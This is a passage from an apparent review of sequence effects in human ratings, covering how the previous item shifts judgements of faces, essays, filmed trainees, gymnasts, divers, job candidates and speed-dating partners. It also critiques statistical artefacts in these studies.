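Hedonic contrast is contrast in how much people like something. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people evaluated music more positively when it followed bad music. They also cite a 1992 experiment by Schifferstein and Frijters on sweetness. A sweeter sample lowered the rating of the next one, while a higher rating of the previous sample raised it. This resembles the pattern for faces, but participants rated how sweet the samples were rather than how much they liked them, and a very sweet drink can be unpleasant.

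To compare music with faces more directly, Huang and colleagues had 28 women rate three-second clips of 40 ringtones. The standardised weights were +0.17 for the previous rating and −0.09 for the previous ringtone, against +0.21 and −0.11 for faces. The two sets of weights did not differ significantly, so the pattern is not limited to vision. But the ringtone experiment used the same regression as the one on faces, so fading errors might account for some of the contrast.

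All these shuffled experiments may miss contrast that comes from the overall mix of items. In the face experiment by Huang and colleagues, everyone saw the same 80 faces, and only their order varied. *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness* (1987), which Parducci co-wrote, changed the mix and found that the same face got higher ratings when most faces in the series were less attractive, as range–frequency theory predicts.

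The same work found assimilation between faces shown together. A face got lower ratings beside a less attractive one. Successive pairs still showed contrast, which was greater on a 5-point scale than on a 101-point scale. Kramer and Jones found less conclusive signs of assimilation to visible neighbours. When analysed alone, the previous face had a significant positive influence only in the experiments where it stayed on the screen, but the difference between their first two experiments was not significant. The next face had no detectable influence even when participants could see it, perhaps because they had not yet judged it.

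### Similar and dissimilar neighbours

Selective accessibility predicts that people assimilate items that seem alike, so assimilation should weaken when the category changes. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (2013) tests this with photographs of men and women, half White and half Chinese. In the first experiment, 34 White European students rated 200 faces from 1 to 10, with White and Chinese faces in separate blocks. Successive ratings correlated at 0.17 for White faces and 0.15 for Chinese faces, which indicates assimilation.

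Across both blocks, the correlation was 0.22 when the previous face was the same sex and 0.11 when it was the other sex. The difference was clear for White faces but not for Chinese ones. Another 32 students saw men and women in separate blocks, with White and Chinese faces mixed. They showed no reliable assimilation when the race changed from one face to the next. A third experiment mixed both race and sex, and assimilation was stronger between faces that shared both than between faces that shared neither.

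The researchers concluded that people sort faces by race first and notice differences of sex mainly within their own race. All participants in the first two experiments were White, so the results don't show whether Chinese raters would do the reverse.

Part of the difference in the first experiment may also come from how the analysis combined pairs. If women's faces get higher ratings than men's on average, same-sex pairs will correlate even without a sequence effect, because both faces in a pair come from the higher or the lower group. Opposite-sex pairs will correlate negatively for the same reason. When the researchers analysed men after men and women after women separately, the four correlations averaged 0.15, not 0.22. The influence of shared sex is therefore probably smaller than the combined figures suggest.

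More extreme changes of category weaken contrast too. Huang and colleagues had 30 women rate faces and ringtones in alternation, speaking their ratings aloud. A ringtone's pleasantness had no detectable effect on the rating of the next face (−0.002), but the rating given to the ringtone still pulled the face rating towards it (+0.07). Ringtone ratings did show contrast with the previous ringtone, two items back (−0.08). The corresponding result for faces was weaker and not statistically significant.

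Assimilation does not always persist after such a change. Huang and colleagues report that Pegors and colleagues found no sequence effects when they alternated faces with places, which people rated for temperature. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports that changing the order of a set of pictures, including animals, objects, people and scenes, did not make repeated beauty ratings more variable. This test could miss small shifts, since a typical shift of 0.2 points would add only 0.04 to the variance of a rating.

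### Exposure, delay and feedback

Exposure time may partly explain why studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016), in *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception*, found assimilation between faces of the same sex shown for as little as 56 milliseconds. The effect grew as exposure increased to 250 milliseconds, then stayed level up to one second. Kramer and Pustelnik note that face experiments with exposures of up to a second tend to find assimilation, while those with exposures of three seconds or more find contrast from the previous face. Pegors and colleagues varied exposure within their own experiments and found that longer exposure strengthened the contrast but not the assimilation to the previous rating. Because adaptation also grows with exposure, they took this as a sign that the previous face changed how people saw the next one.

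Exposure time alone does not determine whether ratings show contrast or assimilation, though. *Sequential effects in preference decision* reports assimilation after people looked at a photograph without rating it, and Kramer and Pustelnik point out that one of its experiments also used three-second exposures. They suggest that the result may differ because the second photograph was always neutral, because participants had to detect a dot while viewing the first, or because the sample was too small.

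Spending several minutes reading a chatbot's answer is no reason to expect an especially strong contrast effect, because adaptation to a face has no obvious counterpart in reading an argument or checking a calculation. Contrast between long texts would more likely come from comparing their merits, and these experiments provide no estimate of its size.

Sequence effects between faces also fade quickly. When Huang and colleagues included the last two ratings in their analysis, the most recent had a weight of 0.18 and the one before it 0.07. Kramer and Jones review evidence that assimilation weakens as the gap between items grows, although one set of experiments still detected it after six seconds. Researchers have not tested whether a pause of several minutes would weaken assimilation when someone is rating long answers.

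Feedback weakened the influence of both the previous rating and the previous face. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, 32 women saw the average rating of each face for 0.8 seconds after giving their own. The weight of the previous rating shrank to 0.14, and the weight of the previous face, which measures contrast, shrank to −0.07. The researchers describe the contrast as eliminated, although the remaining effect was just significant (p = 0.047). They argue that the feedback disrupted the visual trace of the previous face. It may also have helped people notice and correct for rating too generously or harshly, which would shrink both weights.

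Changing how people responded made less difference. When people spoke their ratings, the pull fell from 0.21 to 0.16, but the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.057). In the last experiment by Kramer and Jones, the rating options formed a circle around the face and the cursor returned to the centre each time, so every answer took equal effort. The pull was still 0.26. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* (2017) reports assimilation even on a sliding scale without numbers. Repeated hand movements and familiar numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

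Warnings may not help much either. According to *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Tousignant and Bodner found that contrast in beauty ratings of photographs persisted even when they warned people about it. But Arteaga (2025) reports in *The impact of image order and respondent instructions on subjective image ratings* that both the order of photographs and guidance on how to use the scale affected ratings in a YouGov survey. A rubric gives raters more guidance than a warning or a note about the scale, because it specifies which qualities to look for and how much each should count. The people rating faces and ringtones had no such criteria, and most were students with no training in the task.

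## Experiments with essay graders and medical examiners

Teachers and examiners have criteria, and many have training and years of practice, so the last piece of work they marked might influence them less. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by having two groups of raters mark the same middling piece of work, such as an average essay. One group marks good essays first, and the other marks poor ones. The researchers then compare the marks the two groups gave the average essay.

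Choosing at random which graders see the good essays avoids the problem that generous moods cause in many of the face experiments. Moods should be about the same in both groups, so mood can't explain a consistent difference in the average essay's mark.

But the design measures only the net effect of the push away from the earlier essays and the pull towards their marks. With only two groups, it also can't show whether the good essays or the poor ones moved the mark. If the average essay gets 12 out of 20 after good essays and 14 after poor ones, the good essays may have lowered its mark by two, or the poor ones may have raised it by two. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes how Daly and Dickson-Markman dealt with this in 1982 by adding one group that rated the essay by itself and another that rated it after essays of varied quality.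 They still found that the mark depended on what came before.

Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, likewise argue that the standard design leaves the results ambiguous. They had 123 students rate an average filmed lecture after two good lectures, after two poor ones, or with no lecture before it. The last group provides a baseline, but it saw the average lecture first, while the other groups saw it third. A comparison group that sees earlier items of mixed quality avoids this difference in position. Bravo and Kravitz used such a group for written scripts about instructors and students, and found that poor earlier scripts shifted the rating of an average script more than good ones did.

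### Essays, warnings and model answers

In the best-known early experiment, by Hales and Tokar (1975), student teachers marked two average essays after a block of five others. They gave the average essays significantly lower marks when the first five were good than when the first five were poor. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980) found the same kind of shift, and it was larger for average essays than for good or poor ones.

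Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* that most of the raters in these experiments were inexperienced and untrained, and marked only a few essays each. Their own records of trained exam markers show assimilation rather than contrast. Spear's experiments in the 1990s partly address this objection, because she had practising teachers mark genuine science reports, which should leave less room for taste than essays do. Good reports still got better marks after weaker work, and poor reports got worse marks after stronger work. The effect was larger after two reports of contrasting quality than after one.

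Markers normally compare essays with each other as they read. Meadows and Billington describe a 1991 study in which Vaughan asked raters to talk into a tape recorder while grading. The raters remarked on whether an essay was better or worse than the previous one, and the essays seemed to merge into one long text in their minds. However, a rater can notice that an essay is worse than the last one and still give it the right mark.

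Hughes and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the effect:

- In 1980 they compared analytic marking, which has strict guidelines on how much to award for style, originality, grammar and so on, with a single overall judgement. Markers were equally susceptible under both methods.
- In 1983 they warned one group of markers about the effect. They warned a second group too, and also had them sort the essays into quality categories and reread them before giving final grades. A third group got no warning. All three showed about the same shift.
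- In 1984 they gave markers model essays to refer to while marking, and the effect persisted. Hughes and Keeling concluded that it may be "an unavoidable concomitant of essay scoring" when the quality of the writing is what counts.

Meadows and Billington report the direction of these shifts but not their size, so it is hard to tell whether the experiments could have detected a modest improvement. They also do not rule out that model essays help more in subjects where markers check facts.

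Evidence conflicts on whether practice within a session reduces contrast effects. Hughes and colleagues found that contrast tended to disappear after markers had graded a number of essays, and suggested that the markers' standards had settled by then. But when the researchers placed the block of good or poor essays late in the series, it shifted the next mark as much as a block near the start. This suggests that the most recent essays count most. If markers judged against an average of everything they had read, a late block should have had less effect, because it would make up a smaller part of that average. Spear also doubted that reading through several pieces before marking would protect the first few from contrast effects.

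Contrast effects are a concern for exam boards that hand out work in blocks. AQA, a British board, tells its examiners to mark one school at a time, so an examiner may start one school's scripts right after marking many from a much stronger school.

### Doctors scoring filmed trainees

Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues moved from student raters to doctors who assess trainees as part of their job. They used the Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX), in which an experienced doctor watches a trainee see a patient and scores the consultation. Scores run from 1 (well below expectations) through 3 (borderline) to 6 (well above expectations).

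In 2011, 41 doctors from England and Wales took part online in the first experiment. The trainees they watched on screen followed scripts that set the standard of each performance, according to *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), a press release from Eva's university, UBC. Twenty doctors scored three good performances and 21 scored three poor ones, and then all of them scored the same three borderline performances. The borderline performances averaged 2.7 after good ones and 3.4 after poor ones, a difference of 0.67 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07).

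This changed many verdicts. The doctors gave a failing score in 33 of 60 assessments (55%) after good performances, but in only 15 of 63 (24%) after poor ones. They gave a passing score in 5 of 60 after good performances and 25 of 63 after poor ones. Both gaps are about 31 percentage points.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) later summarised the experimental findings in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*. They report a typical effect of d = 0.6, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They attribute 24% of the variance in scores to contrast and 18% to the examiners' general strictness. These figures add up to 42%, close to the 45% that the original analysis attributed to the two jointly.

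These shares don't show that context generally matters more than strictness. The researchers estimated each doctor's strictness from only three ratings, a noisy measure that probably understates the influence of strictness. They also chose predecessors that were clearly good or clearly poor. Context would probably have explained less of the variance with more moderate ones.

The size of the effect also varies between the experiments. In the second experiment (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013, *'You're certainly relatively competent'*), about 50 consultants scored the same videos either from best to worst or from worst to best. Consultants who saw the best videos first gave an average score of 2.97, compared with 3.50 for those who saw the worst first (d = 0.52). The difference was significant for the good and borderline performances.

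Reversing the order changes both the position and the neighbours of each good or poor video. The good performances came first in one order and last in the other. When they came first, the doctors may have scored them lower because they were saving the top scores, as the calibration account predicts. That account can't easily explain the borderline result, because the borderline performances came between the others in both orders and were far from the ends of the scale.

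The doctors also estimated what percentage of other trainees would do better on the same task. This question should have made them think about trainees in general, but their estimates still shifted, averaging 57% when the best videos came first and 43% when the worst came first. The doctors' confidence was unrelated to the size of the effect, so asking raters how sure they are would be a poor way to find the affected scores.

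One earlier performance is enough to produce contrast. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 61 clinicians to three groups, each of which saw a good, a borderline and a poor performance in a different order. Each performance came first in one group, which provided a baseline, and second in another. The borderline performance scored 3.55 when it came first and 2.96 straight after the good one (d = 0.7). The good performance scored 4.36 when it came first and 5.01 straight after the poor one (d = 1.3). The second effect is more than twice the "typical" one, but part of it may again come from raters avoiding high scores at the start. Judging by the scores over the whole series, the clinicians seemed to respond to an average of recent performances, not only to the last one.

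The score for the poor performance did not shift significantly. Bravo and Kravitz similarly found contrast for average and good scripts but none for poor ones. Perhaps a serious failing is obvious whatever came before it, or poor work is already so near the bottom of the scale that its score can't fall much further. But Spear's teachers marked poor reports down after good ones, so this is not a general rule.

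### What the raters noticed

An earlier item might change only the score a rater gives, or also what the rater notices. The clinicians in the 2015 experiment wrote feedback on each performance, and its tone shifted in the same direction as the scores. In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates examined the content of this feedback by asking 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, to sort the comments on each performance into piles by similarity. The sorters did not know which performance the writer had seen first. The researchers then used a statistical method to find groups of comments that many sorters had put together.

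More assessors wrote entirely complimentary comments about the good trainee's communication after watching the poor performance, in which the trainee communicated badly. When the good performance came first, more of them suggested improvements. Most assessors who saw the borderline performance first described that trainee's questions to the patient as reasonably thorough and relevant. Only one did so after watching the good trainee take a detailed history, and more criticised the borderline trainee for asking disorganised, closed questions. Neither the scores nor the mix of comments shifted significantly for the poor performance.

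These results fit the idea that comparison draws attention to differences, much like the search for differences in Mussweiler's model. A theory about how raters use the scale would not by itself predict that they mention different features. But the comments were meant as feedback for the trainee, and an assessor who had already chosen a low score may have looked for faults to justify it. So the study can't show whether the change in attention caused the change in score.

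Filmed lectures provide similar evidence. In *Effects of previous performance on evaluations of present performance*, two poor lectures raised the evaluation of the average lecture that followed. Raters who had seen the poor lectures also gave more favourable answers about how often the lecturer had done certain things than raters who had seen two good ones. When another 71 people rated the average lecture from memory a day later, the contrast was weak and not statistically significant, so distorted memories of the lecture don't seem to explain the first result.

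### Identical videos in a real exam

The experiments used a few videos that differed sharply in quality, but real exams have more candidates, most of them closer in ability. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, therefore analysed scores from a British clinical assessment and from a series of short interviews at a Canadian university. Candidates tended to score lower when those just before them had scored higher, and the relation was stronger for the average of the last three candidates than for the last one. This relation explained up to 11% of the variance and persisted after examiners had judged several candidates.

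Part of this negative correlation between consecutive scores can arise without any bias. Within a small group, the strongest candidate can only follow weaker ones, and the reverse is true of the weakest. Comparing candidates within such groups therefore produces a slight negative correlation even when the examiners are perfectly consistent.

A 2022 study by Yeates and colleagues was better controlled. It used data from an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) taken by 113 third-year students at Keele University's medical school in England. In an OSCE, students rotate through short practical tasks with a different examiner at each. Examiners scored each performance from 1 to 4 in five areas and gave an overall grade from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 6 to 27.

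Between live candidates, some examiners also used a tablet to score videos of students. Some of them saw one pair of videos early and another pair late, while others saw the pairs in the reverse order. The analysis covers 157 scores from 38 examiners. The same performances averaged 19.9 when they appeared among the first eight and 18.6 when they appeared later (d = 0.35). Because the recorded performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter.

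This is a serial-position effect. About 24% of performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a 1.3-point change to alter the result. The finding is tentative because the larger analysis of all the live and video scores found only a small decline (0.06 points per position), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

To look for contrast, Yeates and colleagues compared each video's average score with the scores its examiner had given to the previous three candidates (fewer near the start). Weak predecessors had scored a mean of 3.6 points below the video's average, and strong ones 3.1 points above it. The videos averaged 18.9 after weak predecessors and 19.5 after strong ones. This small difference was in the direction of assimilation but was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

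The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for this difference of roughly −0.8 to +2.0 points, where a negative number means contrast. An effect of d = 0.6, as in the summary of the earlier experiments, would be about −2.2 points on this scale, which is outside the interval. A contrast effect of up to about d = 0.2 would be inside it.

In the larger, more precise analysis, the next score fell by 0.016 points for each extra point in the average of the previous three, with an interval from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.06. At the lower limit, a candidate would lose about 0.3 points if that average were three points higher.

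However, these intervals account only for random error. The researchers controlled when the videos appeared, but the quality of the preceding candidates varied by chance. They also measured that quality by the scores the same examiner had just given, so a period of lenient scoring could raise both those scores and the video's, hiding some of the contrast effect. The evidence about contrast is therefore weaker than the evidence about drift, which comes from the early–late comparison.

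### Possible reasons for the null result

Yeates and colleagues suggest several features of the exam that might have prevented contrast. They did not vary any of these features, so their study can't show which, if any, mattered.

The first is the marking scheme. The examiners scored separate areas with prompts written for the specific task, whereas the earlier experiments used generic scales. Scoring separate areas is probably not enough on its own to prevent contrast effects, because the clinicians in the 2015 video experiment also scored seven areas, and analytic marking did not prevent them among the essay markers. Task-specific prompts might still help, since they describe what a trainee should do in that consultation.

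The examiners also received the correct diagnosis in advance, which left them less to work out and might have made them rely less on comparison with the last candidate. Doctors who assess a trainee at work have less attention for the assessment because they also have to diagnose the patient and make sure that the patient gets safe care. This explanation is plausible, but the doctors in the online experiments had no real patient to look after either, and they still showed contrast.

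Several months before the exam, the examiners had scored benchmark videos and discussed their scores together. Evidence that such training works is limited. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* cites a study in which anaesthetists trained with poor, medium and good examples but did not become more accurate. The Keele examiners still differed greatly in strictness, with estimated averages from 12.3 to 26.9, so it is doubtful that they had all adopted the same standard. The doctors in the 2015 video experiment had also received assessment training.

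Switching between live candidates and videos may have weakened any contrast effect. Examiners knew when they were watching a video, and the face and ringtone experiments suggest that contrast weakens when the kind of item changes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the larger analysis consisted mostly of live candidates following other live candidates and also found no contrast effect.

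The last possibility is that neighbouring candidates were too similar to produce much contrast. The preceding candidates' average was a fail in only 36% of the "weak" cases and reached the standard for a good performance in only 30% of the "strong" ones. Yeates and colleagues had earlier found the greatest contrast where successive performances differed most.

However, the average gaps don't look especially small. In the 2015 experiment, the good and borderline performances differed by 0.81 points when each came first, which is 16% of the scale's range. The gaps in the exam were 15% and 17% of the range. But the exam figures compare one examiner's scores for the live candidates with the average of all examiners' scores for the video, so part of each gap reflects the examiner's strictness rather than the quality of the performances. The real differences in quality were probably smaller, and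 a smaller difference between neighbouring performances remains a plausible explanation. If it is correct, raters who score answers from several similar chatbots should show less contrast than raters whose batches mix excellent answers with useless ones.

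## Records of sports judging, exam marking and other real decisions

Contests, exams and job interviews produce far more scores than any experiment, and the people scoring have good reason to be accurate. But researchers working from records can't control the order of the items. Strong competitors may perform near each other in the order, which can look like assimilation, and small groups can produce the same artificial negative correlation as in the medical exams. Both problems affect the studies of sport, whose findings differ on the direction of the effect.

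### Gymnastics

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, analysed gymnastics scores from the 2004 Athens Olympics and found assimilation, meaning that scores shifted towards the previous gymnast's score. Zhao and colleagues report that the correlation between a gymnast's score and the previous gymnast's was 0.31 after controlling for starting order. According to Slate (2012), the previous performance could shift a score by up to 0.2 points. A shift of that size could easily decide a medal. The American gymnast Jordyn Wieber, for example, won a world title by 0.033 points, according to the same article.

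However, the starting order in Athens was not random. Coaches tend to send their best gymnast last, which by itself makes consecutive gymnasts similar in quality. Controlling for starting position accounts for a steady rise in quality but not for clusters, such as several strong teammates in a row followed by several weaker gymnasts from another country.

In follow-up experiments, Damisch and colleagues had students or experienced gymnastics judges score performances in the laboratory, where starting order can't explain the results. According to Kramer, they varied how similar the gymnasts seemed, either by first giving participants a task designed to make them look for similarities or differences, or by presenting the two gymnasts as coming from the same country or from different ones. Scores showed assimilation when the gymnasts seemed similar and contrast when they seemed different, as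 selective accessibility predicts. So judges can shift in either direction, but these experiments could involve a single pair of performances, and it is unclear whether people judge a whole competition the same way.

Later records do not show the assimilation found in Athens. *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2015) found that scores at the 2009 world championships rose through the competition but did not depend on the preceding gymnast. The data came from the qualifying round, where coaches could still influence the order.

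Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, avoided this problem by using only finals on a single apparatus, where officials draw lots for the starting order. They collected 1,434 routines from 18 European championships, world championships and Olympic Games between 2009 and 2017. To check that the order was random, they compared each gymnast's starting position in the final with their rank in qualifying, and found an average correlation of 0.00. When the previous gymnast's score was one standard deviation higher, the next score was 0.013 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.028). The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.07 to +0.04, far below the 0.31 from Athens.

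The non-random order is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but two others are possible. Gymnastics changed its scoring system after 2004. One panel now scores the difficulty of a routine, while another starts from 10 and deducts points for faults in its execution. Joustra and colleagues analysed the execution scores, where a list of deductions may leave judges less room to compare routines than the old system did. The finalists were also the best eight or so gymnasts on each apparatus, so consecutive gymnasts may have been too similar in quality to produce much of an effect.

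Joustra and colleagues found a serial-position effect among women but not men. Women's execution scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each later place in the order. They suggest that judges have more discretion in women's gymnastics because they also assess artistry, though women may also perform better when they know what score they need.

More recent results for men are similar. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, studied 580 appearances in men's finals from 2013 to 2024 and found no overall relation between starting place and final rank or medals. But on the pommel horse, gymnasts in the second half of the order averaged 8.41 for execution, compared with 8.07 in the first half. With six apparatuses and several tests on each, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

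### Diving and the arithmetic of small groups

Kramer's study of synchronized diving is the main sports evidence for contrast. It covers 3,872 scores from eight Olympic finals, four each in 2012 and 2016. Eight pairs competed in each final, with five rounds for women and six for men. Eleven judges scored every dive from 0 to 10. For each judge and each round, Kramer correlated every score with the one before it, then pooled the results for each final. The table shows these correlations with their 95% confidence intervals.

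| Event | London 2012 | Rio 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's 10 m platform | −0.33 (−0.42 to −0.23) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| Women's 3 m springboard | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.11) |
| Men's 10 m platform | −0.32 (−0.41 to −0.24) | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.15) |
| Men's 3 m springboard | −0.25 (−0.32 to −0.18) | −0.36 (−0.46 to −0.25) |

The eight correlations average about −0.21. Kramer interprets the negative values as contrast, which assumes that unbiased judges would produce a correlation of zero. A short calculation, not in Kramer's article, shows that they would not.

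Suppose one dive in a round of eight is 0.7 points better than the round's average. The differences from the average must add up to zero, so the other seven dives are 0.7 points below it in total, or 0.1 points each on average. If the order is random, any of those seven is equally likely to come immediately before the good dive. The previous dive will therefore be 0.1 points below average, on average, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to a poor dive. In a random order of n items, the expected correlation between neighbours is roughly

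−1/(n − 1)

For eight dives this is −1/7, or about −0.14. Perfectly consistent judges would thus produce about two-thirds of the average correlation that Kramer found.

The remaining −0.07 might still be contrast. Five of the eight confidence intervals lie entirely below −0.14, but the two for the women's events in Rio lie entirely above it, which would indicate assimilation by the same standard. However, the intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if each judge's scores in each round were separate evidence, when all 11 judges watched the same dives. A computer also draws the order only once per final, so a strong pair that happens to follow a weak one in the first round follows it in every round.

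The data therefore contain only eight random orders. If each final counts as one observation, the average of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to −0.09, which includes −0.14. The diving records are compatible with both moderate contrast and no effect.

They also lack an independent measure of how good each dive was. A pair that has just heard the crowd cheer a superb dive may become nervous and perform worse, and would then deserve a lower score. Kramer suggests that computers might one day judge diving from video. Those measurements would also show whether the dives themselves had changed or only the scores.

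Economists have described the arithmetical problem in other settings. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, warn that subtracting a person's average from each of a limited set of their decisions makes any two of those decisions negatively correlated. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, call a version of it exclusion bias and correct for it by controlling for the average quality of the other candidates in the group.

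The artefact can also be recognised because it is equally strong at every distance. With eight dives in random order, the expected correlation is −0.14 with the dive three places back, the same as with the dive just before. A real effect of the previous item should be stronger than the apparent effect of items further back. Kramer could not make this comparison because a round of eight dives has very few pairs at longer distances.

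The gymnastics finals also had about eight competitors, but the artefact hardly affects the result of Joustra and colleagues because they measured most scores against the average of several years' finals on the same apparatus, usually about 64 routines, rather than one final. But with this pooled average, any difference in strictness between championships would make neighbouring scores more alike, which could hide a little contrast.

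### Exam marks and online reviews

Exam records contain much longer sequences, so the arithmetic of small groups matters less. Their main weakness is that a rater's standards may change over time. The two best-known studies of essay marking both found assimilation. According to Zhao and colleagues, Attali (2011) found that professional raters of a large standardised test gave scores that tended towards their previous ones. The tendency was weaker when more time had passed between two ratings. Attali suggested that professional raters work partly automatically, which would make assimilation more likely.

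Zhao and colleagues studied a 2011 English exam for university entrance in one Chinese province. Students wrote at least 60 words describing an event shown in a series of pictures, and raters scored each essay out of 20. The records contain 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 essays in five days, or about 330 essays per rater per day. A computer distributed the essays randomly. Two raters scored each essay, and a third scored it if their scores differed by four points or more.

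The analysis predicted each score from the share of "high" scores (16 or above) among the rater's previous nine. It adjusted for each rater's average strictness and the student's performance on other parts of the exam. An essay that followed nine high scores got 1.79 points more than one that followed none. Nine high scores in a row were rare, so comparing four with one is more realistic. That difference was 0.59 points, or about 13% of a standard deviation.

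Slow drift in a rater's leniency could produce the same result, as it could in the face experiments. If a rater is a point too generous for an hour, essays that deserve a 15 get a 16 and count as high scores, and the next essay gets an extra point too. Adjusting for the rater's average strictness over the five days doesn't remove this drift, because generous and strict hours cancel out in that average.

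Raters' standards move over time. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports an experiment in which people rated short stories in random order over two weeks and their ratings gradually became more positive. It also found that judges' scores rose over 20 seasons of a television dance contest, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught a course repeatedly.

The Chinese records show some sign that scoring drifted. Nearly half of the essays had at most one high score among the previous nine. If high scores came independently and at a constant rate, fewer than 10% of essays would then have had four or more high scores among the previous nine. The actual share was 18.6%, so high scores came in clusters. The assimilation that Zhao and colleagues estimate seems too weak to cause this, because one extra high score among the previous nine raised the next score by only 0.2 points.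 The clusters more likely came from periods when raters were lenient, or from runs of similar essays that occurred despite the random distribution. Differences in strictness between raters would also contribute, but their average scores were fairly close, ranging from 7.7 to 10.2.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect varied greatly between raters and was indistinguishable from zero for seven of the 88. It was weaker among experienced raters and stronger among those whose essays often needed a third rating. They see this as a sign that poor raters rely more on their earlier scores. But a rater whose leniency drifts will also disagree with colleagues more often, so drift would produce the same pattern.

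They report that the errors in neighbouring scores were independent, but this check can't distinguish drift from real assimilation, because both would make neighbouring errors alike. A better test would replace the rater's own previous scores with the scores other raters gave the same essays, since one rater's temporary leniency would not affect those.

Large exams do not always show assimilation either. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of the United States medical licensing exam that used a similar method and found contrast.

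Online reviews provide much larger samples, though nobody randomises what people review. An analysis of more than 2.2 million Yelp ratings, mostly of local businesses, and 4.2 million Amazon ratings of films and television found that reviewers' ratings moved away from their previous ones, a contrast effect that faded over several reviews. Gradual changes in a reviewer's leniency would have made successive ratings more alike. Arithmetic could explain part of the effect, because deviations from a reviewer's own average must sum to zero. For someone who has written ten reviews, this implies a correlation of about −0.11 between any two deviations, but that correlation would not fade as the reviews got further apart.

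The main rival explanation is that reviewers choose what to review next. After a terrible meal, someone may pick a restaurant they already trust, and after a wonderful one, they may try somewhere new. The next rating would then differ from the last because the restaurant really was better or worse. People may also be more likely to post a review when an experience differs from their last one, and having a large dataset solves neither problem.

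### Interviews and speed dates

Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the quality of the previous candidate without using the interviewer's own rating. Their larger dataset covers 29,466 interviews with 14,733 candidates for a German scholarship programme, where each interviewer saw 12 candidates over two days. The other covers 8,423 interviews at a consulting company, where interviewers usually saw three candidates a day. The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, and neither organisation set a daily quota.

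Three people assessed each candidate independently. For each interviewer's rating, Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the candidate's quality by averaging the other two assessors' ratings. Those two had seen the candidate after different people, and the interviewer's generous mood could not affect their average.

Candidates got lower ratings when the previous candidate was better. In the scholarship interviews, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality lowered the rating about 25% as much as an equal decrease in the candidate's own quality. At the consulting company, the figure was about 45%. The analysis does not include the interviewer's own previous rating, so this contrast is a net effect.

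The arithmetic of small groups can't explain this result. Radbruch and Schiprowski controlled for the other candidates' quality and also compared the influence of candidates at different distances in the interview order. In the scholarship interviews, the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. Later candidates also had some influence, presumably because interviewers could revise their ratings at the end.

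The shift was large enough to change outcomes. After a "yes" vote, the next scholarship candidate's chance of a "yes" fell by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 37%. At the consulting company it fell by about 13 points, from an average of 31%. A person's chance of getting the scholarship or job was about a fifth lower when one more of the two candidates who preceded them, in separate interviews, received a "yes".

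In the scholarship interviews, the contrast effect shrank from about 10 percentage points for the second and third candidates to about 3 points for the last three. It was roughly half as large when at least an hour separated two interviews, and close to zero after a night's break. Neither training nor experience from earlier interview days made a difference.

Contrast was also stronger between similar candidates. Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many characteristics two candidates shared, such as gender and field of study. A "yes" vote for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chance by about 8 points when the previous candidate was the more similar of the two preceding candidates, and by about 2 points when the previous candidate was the less similar. This is hard to reconcile with the gymnastics experiments, in which similarity led to assimilation. Interviewers may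 find it easier to compare two economists than an economist and a musician, and then notice mainly how the two economists differ. The influence also came mostly from pairs with a large gap in quality, as in the experiments with medical examiners.

It is less clear why interviews show contrast and essay marking shows assimilation. If drift accounts for much of the essay result, the two findings may not conflict. The tasks also differ. An interviewer meets a handful of people and may remember the last one vividly, whereas an essay rater who reads hundreds of short texts on the same topic in a day probably forgets most of them.

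Speed daters, like interviewers, meet a short series of people and decide about each one. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that people were less likely to want to see someone again if the previous partner had been more attractive. Men accounted for almost all of the effect.

The main rival explanations are that people learn how attractive the group is, or that they allow themselves a fixed number of acceptances. Both would give earlier partners a lasting influence, but only recent partners mattered. An earlier version of the study, Bhargava (2012), also reports that the effect was larger for moderately attractive partners and weakened somewhat as people met more partners. In the marking experiments, the scores of average essays similarly shifted more than those of good or poor ones.

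The arithmetic of small groups could distort this result too, but it would make earlier partners seem as influential as the most recent one, and they were not.

### Asylum hearings, loans and baseball

Chen and colleagues studied three kinds of yes-or-no decision and found that people tended to alternate. They attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy.

- **Asylum judges in the United States.** Courts assign cases randomly to their judges, who hear them in the order of filing. Judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The main danger is that the mix of cases changes over time, so the analysis controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum.
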